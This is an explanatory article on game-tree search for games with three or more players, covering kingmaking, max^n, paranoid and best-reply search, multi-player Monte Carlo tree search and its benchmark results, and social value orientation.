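# Search in multi-player games with changing alliances as a test of agents that model each other

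## Why a third player changes a game

A multi-player game, such as Risk, Hearts or Diplomacy, has three or more players who each receive their own payoff. Checkers, chess and Go have only two players, and whatever one wins the other loses, so a program can pick good moves without knowing what its opponent is like. In a multi-player game a program usually needs to know something about its rivals, because they can help or harm one another as well as the program. Players form alliances, which are understandings between some of them to help or spare each other. The rules do not enforce these alliances, and players drop them as the position changes. Researchers in artificial intelligence therefore use multi-player games to study agents (programs that choose their own actions) that have to model each other.

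Nim is small enough to show the difficulty completely. Players take turns removing one or more stones from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone overall wins. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo play in that order, starting with a pile of two stones and a pile of three.

Ann cannot force a win. If she empties either pile, Ben takes the whole of the other. If she takes two stones from the pile of three, piles of two and one remain, and Ben cannot win. If he then empties either pile, Cleo takes what is left. If he takes one stone from the pile of two, Cleo and Ann must take one stone each, and Ann gets the last. So Ben decides whether Ann or Cleo wins. If Ann instead starts by taking one stone from the pile of three, two piles of two remain. To keep a chance of winning, Ben must take a single stone. Cleo then faces piles of two and one and decides whether Ann or Ben wins. Ann's only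 other first move, taking one stone from the pile of two, leads to the same choice for Cleo.

Ann therefore has to guess. If she thinks Ben would prefer her to Cleo with probability *p*, and Cleo would prefer her to Ben with probability *q*, she should leave the choice to Ben when *p* is larger than *q*. She can't estimate either number from the rules of Nim. An estimate of what another player wants or will do is called an opponent model.

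### Kingmaking

Board-game players call someone in Ben's position a kingmaker, meaning a player who cannot win but decides who does. *Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) uses the word in the same sense. The position with piles of one and two is the standard example in the mathematical literature, and both *Stable Winning Coalitions* (Loeb, 1996) and *Three-player impartial games* (Propp, 1998) rely on it.

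Positions in which nobody can force a win are normal in three-player games. Propp proved that this is true of every three-player Nim position with two piles of two stones, whatever the other piles are. If a player goes on to win from such a position, the game must at some point have passed from a position in which they could not force a win to one in which they could. The winner's own move cannot have caused this change, because they could then have forced the win before making it. Another player must have made the deciding move, and that move need not have been a blunder.

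Duncan's *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* gives an example from Yavalath, a game on a hexagonal board in which a line of four pieces wins and a line of exactly three loses. Black is to move and cannot win. Red threatens to complete a line of four on the next turn, and White has a winning formation elsewhere. White wins if Black blocks Red, and Red wins otherwise. Yavalath's three-player rules require a player to block the next player's immediate win, so Black must block Red and let White win. The rule makes the outcome predictable, but it covers only wins on the next turn, so a player may still deliberately set up a rival's later win.

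### Game trees and payoff vectors

The same gap appears when a computer tries to solve such a position. The computer works with a game tree, in which the root is the current position, the branches are legal moves and the leaves are finished games. Each leaf has a payoff vector, a list of numbers showing how good the outcome is for each player. With the players in the order Ann, Ben, Cleo, a win for Ann at Nim is (1, 0, 0) and a win for Cleo is (0, 0, 1). Korf (1991) observes in *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* that the vector has the form (x, −x) when there are only two players and their interests are opposed. A single number is then enough.

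Working upward from the leaves solves a small two-player game. At each node, the player to move takes the branch that is best for them, and the node gets that branch's value. Loeb shows where this procedure fails with three players. A node is a win for the player to move if any of its branches is, and a win for a rival if every branch is a win for that rival. But if some branches are wins for one rival and some for the other, Loeb finds that the node cannot be evaluated without "some psychological information" about the player to move. For example, Ben, facing piles of two and one, compares (1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1), and he gets zero in both.

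A convention can supply the missing information. Duncan recounts that around 1950, while playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, John McCarthy proposed a revenge rule, under which a player who cannot win hurts the player who has hurt them most. Duncan objects that it may be unclear who that is. Propp raises the more serious objection that a strategy relying on this rule works only if the other players can tell that they have lost. To tell, they must read the game tree down to its leaves, and it is hard to see why someone who can do that would still be playing. Propp also describes a theory by Bob Li that settles the choice through scoring, by ranking the losers by how recently they moved. Ben would then come second if he let Cleo win and third if he let Ann win, so he would choose Cleo. Both conventions give a definite answer, but it is reliable only if the other players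 follow the same convention.

### What two players can count on

Much of the theory behind game-playing programs comes from a setting where none of this arises. A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. In a mixed strategy, the player picks moves at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, however many players take part. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the others' combined loss.

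In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium is worth far more than its definition suggests. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, x a mixed strategy for the first player and y one for the second. The first player's average payoff is then xᵀAy, which is every entry in the table weighted by how often it comes up. The minimax theorem, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state it, is:

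max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does. The middle is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The two are equal, and this shared number V is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors V is 0, and choosing each option with probability one third guarantees an average payoff of 0, even against an opponent who knows the plan.

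Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, and the first player takes her strategy from one while the second takes his from the other. Her strategy guarantees her at least V whatever he does, and his limits her to at most V whatever she does. She therefore gets exactly V and neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this pair is also an equilibrium. The players need not agree on anything beforehand. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

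In a zero-sum game with three players, two of them can still have reasons to cooperate. Brown and Sandholm note that adding a dummy player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The dummy makes no choices and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero, so an outcome worth a and b to the original players becomes (a, b, −a−b). If those two had reasons to cooperate before, they still have them. They may also have the same temptations to cheat, so what Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma can arise even in a zero-sum game.

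### The Lemonade Stand Game

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game in which both two-player guarantees fail. Three players simultaneously place their stands on a beach that runs around an island, each choosing one of twelve places arranged like the hours on a clock. If all three stands are in different places, a player's payoff is the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. For example, stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn 8, 7 and 9. If exactly two players share a place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three share a place, each gets 8. The payoffs add up to 24 in every case.

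Even spacing is an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm describe the game on a continuous ring, where the players can space themselves evenly in infinitely many ways. On the clock, they can do so at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 3, 7 and 11, and everyone earns 8 in each case. If Ann takes 12 from the first arrangement, Ben takes 1 from the second and Cleo takes 11 from the third, each has played a correct part in some equilibrium. But Ann is between the other two and earns 2, while Ben and Cleo earn 11 each.

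The amounts that players can each secure alone also add up to less than the game pays out. Someone who picks one of the twelve places at random averages at least 6 whatever the others do, and two rivals who sit opposite each other can hold anyone to 6, so each player's safe value is 6. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two safe values add up to the whole total, which restates the minimax theorem. Here the three safe values add up to 18 out of 24, and who gets the remaining 6 depends on who works with whom.

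The simplest way for two players to cooperate is to sit opposite each other. Suppose Ann sits at 12 o'clock and Ben at 6 o'clock. Cleo earns 6 wherever she sits, but her position decides how Ann and Ben split the other 18. If she sits at 3 o'clock, they get 9 each. If she sits at 1 o'clock, Ann gets 7 and Ben gets 11. Her choice doesn't affect her own score, at least within a single round, so she resembles the kingmaker in Nim.

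Zinkevich and colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010, each with programs from nine teams and games of 100 rounds. Two players sat opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 22.9% under random play. Someone fell below the safe value in 14.8% of rounds in the first and 1.6% in the second, compared with 41.7% under random play. The 2009 figures exclude one very slow program. Programs by different designers therefore found partners even though they could communicate only through their moves. In a preliminary trial, a program that stayed in one place for the whole game beat a variety of more sophisticated ones, presumably because a player who never moves is easy to sit opposite.

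### Why any alliance can lose a member

The three-player majority game isolates the problem of keeping a partner, as distinct from finding one. Any two of the three players may divide a prize of 1 as they like. Two people alone could not play such a game. Colman credits the sociologist Georg Simmel with apparently being the first to point out that a majority can outvote an individual in a group of three but not in a pair.

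Three players divide a prize of 1 into shares a, b and c. A division is stable if no pair could do better by breaking away together. Since any pair can take the whole prize, stability requires that a + b, a + c and b + c each come to at least 1. Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to sum to at least 1.5, which is more than the prize. Narahari (2012), in *The Core*, works through the same game with a prize of 300, where the shares would have to sum to at least 450.

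The bidding can go on forever. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to take 0.5 each. Cleo, who has nothing, offers Ben 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Ann, now left out, offers Cleo 0.5. Ben then offers Ann 0.6, and so on. An equal three-way split does not stop the bidding, because any two players can drop the third and raise their shares from a third to a half.

Narahari gives two reasons why players might still keep to a division that some pair could improve on. If agreements are binding, a member may be unable to leave without the others' consent. If they are not, a member may still refuse a better offer for fear of where later bargaining will lead. Ben might turn down Cleo's offer of 0.6 because he expects Ann to lure Cleo away next and leave him with nothing. An alliance without enforcement can therefore last because of what its members expect of each other.

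### Teams, common interest and alliances that players form themselves

Many games with more than two players avoid this problem. In football and the team video game Dota 2, the teams are fixed, so the contest is still two-sided. Players have to coordinate with their teammates but, as Hughes and colleagues note, never have to work out who their teammates are. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, any group of players has reason to work together. In So Long Sucker, by contrast, the four players may make deals in front of everyone and break them at any time. *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the game's final stages, includes a position in which a player can be sure of a capture only by making a deal with another player.

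The rules of some games fix how a player should regard another's result. On a fixed team, a teammate's success is one's own and an opponent's success is a loss. In Hanabi, everyone succeeds or fails together. In a two-player zero-sum game, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. Only games in which players form their own alliances require an agent to decide, separately for each other player, whether to help them, hinder them or disregard their result. The agent may also have to change these decisions as the game goes on.

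The loss of the theory's guarantees matters more in some games than in others. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker even though its strategy did not adapt to its opponents and its algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. But Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, class poker with chess and Go as purely adversarial, whereas Diplomacy players need allies. They found that an algorithm trained against copies of itself was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly among several humans, because it had not learned what potential allies expected of it.

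## Tree search with three or more players

Chinese Checkers, Blokus and most other board games have far too many positions for a program to search the tree down to finished games, so it looks only a few moves ahead. At each unfinished position where it stops, an evaluation function (a hand-written rule or a neural network) estimates the payoff vector. To carry these vectors back up to the current position, the program needs a rule for predicting which branch each of the other players will take. The main search algorithms differ mostly in this rule, which also affects how much of the tree a program can skip, and so how far ahead it can look in the time it has.

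*Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives a tree small enough to work through by hand. Ann is the root player, meaning the search is choosing a move for her. She plays a, b or c, and Ben then chooses between two leaves. Cleo does not move, but the third number in each leaf's payoff vector is her payoff.

| Ann's move | Ben's left-hand leaf | Ben's right-hand leaf |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) | (6, 3, 1) |
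| b | (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 5) |

### Max^n

Max^n, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986, assumes that each player maximises their own payoff and, as Korf puts it, is indifferent to what the others receive. When it is Ben's turn, the search picks the option whose vector has the largest second number and passes that whole vector to the node above. When it is Ann's turn, it compares the first numbers. With two players and vectors of the form (x, −x), this is minimax, the standard method for two-player games.

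At b, Ben prefers 5 to 4, so b is worth (3, 5, 2). At a, both leaves give him 3, and at c, both give him 4. Programs usually break such ties by taking the left-hand leaf, which makes a worth (1, 3, 5) and c worth (6, 4, 0). Ann would get 1 from a, 3 from b and 6 from c, so she plays c.

### Why ties matter

Ann's 6 depends on the left-hand rule. If Ben takes the other leaf at c, she gets 1, her lowest payoff in this tree. A search that settles ties to the right would value a at (6, 3, 1) and c at (1, 4, 5), so Ann would play a. In *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, Schadd and Winands settle ties against the root player to make max^n more cautious. Under their rule, a and c are each worth only 1 to Ann, so she plays b. The three rules are all reasonable, but each gives Ann a different move, and Ben's payoffs provide no reason to prefer one rule over the others.

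In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter how Ben breaks a tie, because two outcomes worth the same to him are also worth the same to Ann. Here, when Ben breaks a tie, he chooses whether to favour Ann or Cleo, like the kingmaker in Nim. If he picks the leaf that suits Ann with probability *p*, playing c earns her 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* on average. That is more than the 3 she gets from b only if *p* is above 0.4, and *p* can't be determined from the tree.

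Max^n returns a Nash equilibrium of the tree it searches. But as in the Lemonade Stand Game, that equilibrium guarantees Ann little if the other players follow a different one.

A more detailed account of Ben's preferences would remove the ties, but it could also be wrong. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, measured how much a wrong account affects play in three-player Spades with all cards visible. Players bid the number of tricks they expect to take. They score ten points per trick for making the bid exactly and lose 100 points for every ten tricks they accumulate above their bids. One program tried to avoid these extra tricks, another took as many tricks as it could, and each had a built-in assumption about which kind of player its rivals were. The program that avoided extra tricks won 74.7% of 600 games when both programs' assumptions were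 right. It won 53.5% when it wrongly assumed that its rivals also avoided extra tricks, while their assumption about it was still right.

Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy, soft-max^n, does not break ties. Ben's node passes up a set of outcomes, dropping an option only if every outcome in it is worse for him than every outcome in some other option. Ann can then see that a and c may each bring her 1 or 6 while b brings 3, and choose according to her attitude to risk. Sturtevant and Bowling's program chose the highest average, which here is 3.5 for a or c. In Spades, they had soft-max^n assume only that rivals would rather make their bids than miss them. Against the same opponents, the careful program then won 68.5%, recovering most of the drop from its result with a correct model.

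### What max^n can skip

Two-player programs save most of their effort through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the search has found one move worth 3 to Ann, and then finds that her opponent can answer another move by limiting her to 1. It can skip the other answers to the second move, because this one already makes that move worse for Ann than the first. This reasoning assumes that the opponent wants to lower Ann's payoff. In max^n, Ben wants only to raise his own, so he may never choose a leaf that is bad for Ann.

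Korf showed that some pruning is still possible if no payoff can be negative and the payoffs have a known maximum total, which is 10 in the worked tree. Suppose the search examines c first, breaks the tie to the left and values c at 6 for Ann. At b, Ben's left-hand leaf gives him 4, so he will get at least 4 there and Ann at most 6. Since b cannot improve on c, the search can skip Ben's other leaf. At a, Ben's first leaf gives him only 3, so Ann could still get 7 and the search has to examine his second leaf. Skipping leaves in this way is called shallow pruning, and it works when the amounts that two successive players have already secured add up to the maximum total.

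Two-player alpha-beta can also prune with bounds from much further up the tree, which is called deep pruning. Korf's counterexample shows why max^n cannot. The maximum total is now 9, and Ann already has a move worth (5, 2, 2). Her other move leads to Ben, who can either end the game at (6, 1, 2) or let Cleo choose between two leaves. The first leaf is (2, 2, 5), and the search has not yet examined the second. Cleo will get at least 5 if she chooses, so Ann would get at most 4, less than the 5 she already has. The search still cannot skip the second leaf, because it can change Ben's decision. If Cleo would pick that leaf and it gives Ben 0, Ben will end the game instead, and Ann will get 6.

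If that leaf is (2, 3, 4), Cleo keeps her 5. Ben gets 2 by letting her choose and only 1 by ending the game, so he lets her choose, and Ann should stay with her first move. If the leaf is (3, 0, 6), Cleo would take it and leave Ben with nothing, so he ends the game at (6, 1, 2) and Ann gets 6. Ann would never aim for the leaf itself, but it changes what Ben does and therefore which move she should make.

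Korf then proved that max^n can do no better than shallow pruning, at least for an algorithm that examines leaves in a fixed order and never returns to one it has skipped. Shallow pruning reduces the effective number of moves per position from *b* to about the square root of *b* in the best case, but it does not reduce the growth rate of the tree in the average case. Sturtevant (2013), in *Lecture 9*, explains why it never happens in three-player Hearts. If each player's payoff is the number of points the other two take, a single player can have at most 26 and the three together have 52. Shallow pruning would need two players' payoffs to total 52, which requires both to have 26, but the search already stops as soon as one player has the maximum.

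Speculative pruning gets around Korf's proof because it can return to leaves it has skipped. It adds up what all the players along a line have secured, skips the remaining leaves if the sum reaches the maximum total, and returns to them if a later option, such as Ben's (6, 1, 2), could make them affect the result. Sturtevant (2003), in *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn*, combined it with a stricter method that prunes only when the players in between have no other options left to examine. For a six-move search in Chinese Checkers, the two methods together cut the average number of positions from 1.2 million to 100,000. In Hearts and Spades, they let the search go one to three moves deeper.

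### Paranoid search

Paranoid search does without the missing information by assuming that all the other players act together to minimise the root player's payoff. Each node therefore needs only one value, Ann's payoff. Ann chooses the largest value on her moves, and every other player chooses the smallest. In the worked tree, Ben holds her to 1 at a, 3 at b and 1 at c, so she plays b. If the leaf values are right, this guarantees her at least 3, whatever Ben wants. The forecast of Ben's move at b also happens to be accurate, because he would choose the same leaf out of self-interest.

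Some programs have the opponents minimise Ann's payoff minus the sum of their own. If all the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total S and Ann receives x, this difference is 2x − S, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as Ann's payoff alone.

When every player is on one of two sides, full alpha-beta pruning works again. Suppose the search has valued b at 3 and turns to a. Ben's first leaf there holds Ann to 1, which is less than 3, so the search skips the second. At c the first leaf gives her 6, which doesn't rule c out, so the search must look at both leaves. Trying them in the opposite order would have saved a leaf, which is why programs first try the moves they expect to be strong.

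Deep pruning is safe too. In Korf's example, Cleo's first leaf gives Ann 2, and Ben, now Cleo's ally, can let Cleo choose it. Ann's second move is therefore worth at most 2 to her. Neither Cleo's unseen leaf nor Ben's (6, 1, 2) can raise that limit, since Ben would reject Cleo's choice only for something even worse for Ann.

If three players each have 30 moves per turn and the search looks six moves ahead, the complete tree has 30⁶ leaves, or 729 million. In the best case, paranoid search examines only about 30⁴ of them, or 810,000. For *n* players, *b* moves per turn and a depth of *d*, the best-case number of leaves is about *b* to the power *d*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Speculative pruning has the same best-case growth rate when *b* is large, but it depends on guessing a good move order for several players with different aims. In *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, Sturtevant and Korf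 (2000) tested the paranoid reduction on Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, where it examined a third as many positions as the best of their pruning methods for max^n.

Paranoid search can unrealistically predict that opponents will accept large losses to do the searching player slight harm. Sturtevant's thesis gives an example from Hearts, a game in which points count against a player and the queen of spades is worth 13. Ann leads the queen. One would expect Cleo to capture it with her king and finish with all 19 of the remaining points. Paranoid search instead predicts that Ben will take the queen with his ace, accepting 13 points, so that he can lead a low club and force Ann to take 6. If Ann has another option that is certain to give her exactly 5 points, paranoid search chooses it, though most people would risk taking 6.

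Searching deeper on the assumption that all opponents unite against the player can make play worse. Schadd and Winands cite an analysis of Rolit, a version of Othello for up to four players. In the three-player game on a six-by-six board, neither of the first two players can keep a single point if the other two unite against them. A program that searched the whole game under this assumption would therefore rate all their moves equally. Sturtevant considers the assumption acceptable in Chinese Checkers, where players have few chances to do themselves great harm in order to harm an opponent slightly, but card games offer many such chances.

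Sturtevant's lecture describes paranoid search as max^n with an evaluation function that makes each opponent's payoff the opposite of the searching player's. Max^n and paranoid search are then two of the many choices that a social-range matrix (a table of how much each player values each other player's outcome) can represent.

### Best-reply search

Schadd and Winands designed best-reply search (BRS) to keep some of this caution while looking further ahead. BRS assumes that only one opponent moves between two of Ann's turns and the others pass. It tries every move by every opponent and keeps the one that hurts Ann most. In the worked tree, it would also generate Cleo's replies to a, b and c, as if Ben had passed.

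The values are again single numbers, and alpha-beta pruning applies in full. In one of Schadd and Winands's examples, Ben's replies to Ann's first move leave her with 3 or 9, and Cleo's leave her with 5 or 2, so the move is worth 2. The first reply to her other move leaves her with 1, so the search skips the remaining three. With three players and 30 possible moves per turn, BRS needs about 4,500 leaves in the best case to search two full rounds of play, compared with 810,000 for paranoid search. The difference grows with the number of players. In six-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds a move, both algorithms searched about five layers deep. Those layers included three of the root player's turns under BRS but only the current one under paranoid search.

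Passing is against the rules of many games, so BRS often evaluates positions that could never occur. In a trick-taking card game, for example, the players would end up with different numbers of cards. BRS also overlooks moves by opponents that would help Ann. A revised version, BRS+, avoids the illegal positions by having every opponent move. *Guiding Multiplayer MCTS by Focusing on Yourself* (Baier and Kaisers) describes BRS+ as giving at most one opponent a free choice, while the others play whichever move a fixed ranking puts first. The accuracy of its predictions therefore depends on how good the ranking is.

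Schadd and Winands filled the seats with two kinds of program in every possible mixture, so that equally strong programs would each win half the games. BRS won 72% to 88% of games against max^n in Chinese Checkers, 81% to 95% in the stacking game Focus, and 64% to 69% in Rolit. It also won most games of Chinese Checkers and Focus against paranoid search, but in Rolit it won 29% to 58%, depending on the time limit and the number of players.

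BRS and paranoid search both model opponents poorly but still play well, and Baier and Kaisers offer an explanation. In four-player Chinese Checkers, they played BRS+ against a copy that searched one move less deeply, with 500 games at each depth from two to seven. At depth five, where the search first reaches the root player's second turn, the deeper program won 89.3% of games. At the other depths it won between 40.1% and 56.5%. Searching further into the opponents' moves gave almost no benefit, presumably because the program predicted those moves poorly, while reaching one more of its own moves helped enormously.

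### Multi-player Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree gradually from many simulated games. Each simulation follows promising moves down the existing tree, adds a new position at the bottom, plays the game out from there with random or partly random moves, and uses the result to update the averages along the path. Many programs replace the random playout with an evaluation function. At each node a common rule, known as UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

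average payoff + *k*√(ln *n* / *n*ₐ)

where *n* is the number of visits to the node, *n*ₐ the number of times the search has tried this move there, and *k* a constant. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them.

The multi-player form stores one average per player, and the player to move at each node uses their own. Like max^n, it assumes that each player maximises their own payoff, but it treats ties differently. At c in the worked tree, both leaves give Ben an average of 4, so the exploration term makes the search visit them about equally often, as if Ben tossed a coin. Ann's average approaches 3.5 at both a and c but is close to 3 at b, so MCTS would choose a or c.

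MCTS spends few simulations on moves that have done badly, rather than discarding branches as alpha-beta does. This removes the main reason for assuming hostile opponents. *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, by Nijssen and Winands, compared max^n, paranoid search and BRS with one another, and then compared three versions of MCTS in which the opponents' moves followed the same three assumptions. In three-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds a move, max^n won 0.0% of games, paranoid search 25.9% and BRS 74.1%. Among the MCTS versions, the max^n form won 54.2%, the paranoid form 19.0% and the BRS form 26.8%. The max^n form also did best in Focus and Rolit, and was about level with the paranoid form in Blokus. So the earlier success of paranoid search and BRS owed a lot to pruning.

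With little time, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) may not look far enough ahead to reach the root player's next turn. At a quarter of a second a move, Baier and Kaisers's basic version of MCTS won 46.0% of games against paranoid search and 34.5% against BRS+, averaged over six set-ups. They then changed the program to consider only the top-ranked moves at first and add others later, and to pool its results for a move by the root player across the different moves opponents could make since that player's last turn. With both changes, the win rates rose to 79.6% and 70.9%.

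Assuming that opponents are hostile can still help in MCTS. In *Multiplayer Go*, Cazenave tested programs at three-colour Go on a nine-by-nine board, where three copies of the same program scored 26 to 28 points each. When the first player was paranoid, meaning that its simulations treated the other two as allied against it, it scored 31.7 to their 26.9 and 22.4. Two copies of a program that assumed the most useful partner would help it scored only 18.1 and 23.8 against a paranoid program's 39.1. Programs that could recognise each other and cooperated beat the paranoid one easily. Cazenave had first made winning the only goal, but then a losing player could decide the winner, and programs that rated every move as lost passed. Making points the goal gave losing players a reason to keep playing.

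In *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, Petosa and Balch replaced the playouts with a neural network that predicts one payoff for each player. The network learned from self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. In a three-player version of noughts and crosses, four graduate students each played six games against two copies of the program and won none of them. In a three-player version of Connect 4, they won 5 of 24.

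### Eight games compared

The studies described so far use different games, time limits and evaluation functions, so their rankings are hard to combine. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) reports a much larger comparison in eight games and introduces a new algorithm, Unbounded Max^n.

Unbounded Max^n extends one line at a time, whereas ordinary max^n examines every line to the same depth. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the branch with the highest payoff for the player to move until it reaches a position it has not expanded. It then evaluates the positions one move further on, updates the payoff vectors back along the line, and repeats the process from the current position until time runs out. It does not search further from positions whose exact result it has worked out.

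After the search, the safe decision rule picks the move that the search followed most often from the root, rather than the move with the highest current value, unless an exact result determines the choice. A move that has just risen to first place because of one mistaken estimate will have few visits, so this rule is less likely to choose it. Cohen-Solal calls the version with this rule Safe Unbounded Max^n.

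Each algorithm played 2,700 matches in every three-player game and 3,600 in every four-player game, taking each seat equally often. Its opponents all ran ordinary max^n, and every player had ten seconds per move. Cohen-Solal trained 30 neural networks per game by self-play as evaluation functions, and used them in many combinations so that no result depended on a single network. A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the scores below are averages multiplied by 100.

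A player as good as each of its opponents scores below zero on this scale. Against two opponents, it wins a third of the games and loses two thirds, which gives 33 − 67, or about −33. Against three, it scores 25 − 75, or −50. Draws and shared wins raise both scores, so the results for max^n against copies of itself are the best guide to an equal player's score in each game.

| Game | Max^n | Paranoid | BRS+ | Safe Unbounded Max^n |
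|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadamazons | −45 | −39 | −37 | −40 |
| Blokus | −47 | −37 | −42 | −45 |
| Hey, That's My Fish! | −28 | −25 | −15 | 6 |
| Separed Teamhex | −13 | −9 | −12 | −10 |
| Quadrothello | −48 | −81 | −81 | −12 |
| Three-player Hex | −4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Triinversion | −33 | −36 | −29 | 5 |
| Threehex | −32 | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| Mean as reported | −32.7 | −33.5 | −32.6 | −16.5 |

Safe Unbounded Max^n is well ahead on average, mainly because of its results in Quadrothello, Triinversion and Hey, That's My Fish! Nearly all the improvement came from the safe decision rule, which picks the move once the search has ended. Without it, the program's mean was −31.1, barely better than ordinary max^n.

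The mean scores of max^n, paranoid search and BRS+ are too close to rank the three, but their relative results vary widely between games. Paranoid search scored higher than max^n in six of the eight games, sometimes by very little, but its much lower score in Quadrothello cancelled out that advantage. In this four-player Othello, where each player may place pieces on only half of the board, max^n scored −48 and paranoid search −81, which correspond to win rates of about 26% and under 10% if shared wins are ignored. In Blokus, where players fit tiles of their own colour onto a shared board, max^n scored −47 and paranoid search −37, or about 27% and 32%.

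Cohen-Solal concludes that assuming united opponents works very poorly in Quadrothello, but does not establish which feature of the game is responsible. Restricting players to parts of the board cannot be the whole explanation, because Quadamazons does that too and paranoid search did better than max^n there. Time also matters, since with one second a move the mean for max^n was −33.1, ahead of −37.4 for BRS+ and −38.0 for paranoid search. Cohen-Solal attributes this to the extra depth no longer making up for the wrong forecasts in short searches. A program could in principle change its assumption during a game, as MP-Mix does when one player pulls ahead.

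MCTS with random playouts averaged only −71.3 at its best setting, but it scored −11 in Quadamazons, the best result of any algorithm in that game. Random playouts need no learned evaluation function, so Cohen-Solal infers that the networks for Quadamazons were poor. A low score for another algorithm in that game may therefore be due more to its poor network than to a bad assumption about the opponents.

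The opponents in this study were always max^n players, who maximise their own values and never form an alliance. The assumption behind max^n and Unbounded Max^n was therefore true in every match, and the paranoid assumption was false. Paranoid search still scored higher than max^n in most of the games, which shows how much a deeper search can help. The ranking could be different against opponents who cooperate or bear grudges.

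Even if the root player predicts its opponents correctly, it may be maximising the wrong quantity. Cohen-Solal remarks that maximising one's own value is not necessarily optimal, because the real objective is to finish ahead of the others. In Hey, That's My Fish! the player with the most fish wins, and the networks learned to predict how many fish each player would collect. A max^n player using these predictions would rather lose with 30 fish to a rival with 35 than win with 25 when nobody else has more than 20.

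## Search that weighs the other players' outcomes

Max^n assumes that every opponent is self-interested, and paranoid search assumes that every opponent is hostile to the root player. Human players differ in their motives, and the same person may treat one rival as a friend and another as an enemy. Psychologists have measured such differences since the 1960s, and Socially Oriented Search, an algorithm from 2011, uses the psychologists' way of describing them.

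### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to their own outcome and to someone else's when a choice affects both. In experiments in 1968, Messick and McClintock found three common orientations. Prosocial people try to raise the joint total and keep the shares equal, individualists try to raise their own share, and competitors try to get further ahead of the other person.

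*Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compares the two usual questionnaires. A typical question in the Triple Dominance Measure offers a choice of 480 points each, 540 for the chooser and 280 for the other person, or 480 for the chooser and 80 for the other person. Only a competitor has a reason to pick the last option, which gives the chooser the biggest lead. Anyone whose answers match one orientation on at least six of the nine questions gets that label.

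The Slider Measure has six main questions, each with nine possible splits. In one of them the chooser gets 85 points regardless and decides whether the other person gets 85, 15 or something in between. Ben is in much the same position at c in the worked tree, where he gets 4 from either leaf and decides what Ann gets. The measure turns the average split into an angle, for which Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, give the formula:

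angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50))

An angle below −12.04° counts as competitive, −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, and above 57.15° as altruistic. Someone who valued the other person's points exactly half as much as their own would score about 37°.

Frei and colleagues gave the questions to 1,009 American online workers and retested them over four years. By the end, 397 were still taking part. The average angle was 23.86°. The rank correlation between a person's first and later scores was 0.79 after a week and 0.58 after four years. Whether people considered the other person's outcome at all was more stable than how much weight they gave it.

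The share of people classed as competitors depends on the questionnaire. Among 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, Liu and colleagues classed 13.7% as competitors with the Triple Dominance Measure and 2.7% with the Slider Measure, partly because many of the slider questions offer no competitive option.

Both questionnaires measure how someone treats one stranger. Ann needs to know whether Ben would rather help her or Cleo, and she can't work that out from a single angle for Ben.

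### The social-range matrix

A social-range matrix has a separate number for every pair of players. The entry in row *i* and column *j*, which runs from −1 to 1, is how much player *i* values player *j*'s outcome. Kuznetsov and Schmid (2010), in *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences*, introduced it to study computer networks whose members may be selfish, friendly or malicious. They worked with costs, but the same sum applies to payoffs. If *u*ⱼ is player *j*'s payoff and *c*ᵢⱼ the entry in the matrix, player *i*'s perceived payoff is

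*c*ᵢ₁*u*₁ + *c*ᵢ₂*u*₂ + … + *c*ᵢₙ*u*ₙ

The identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere) describes players who care only about themselves. If every entry is 1, every player wants the largest total payoff. Two players with identical rows want the same outcomes, so they collude without needing an agreement. Kuznetsov and Schmid also proved that multiplying a row by any positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged, because it does not change how that player ranks the outcomes.

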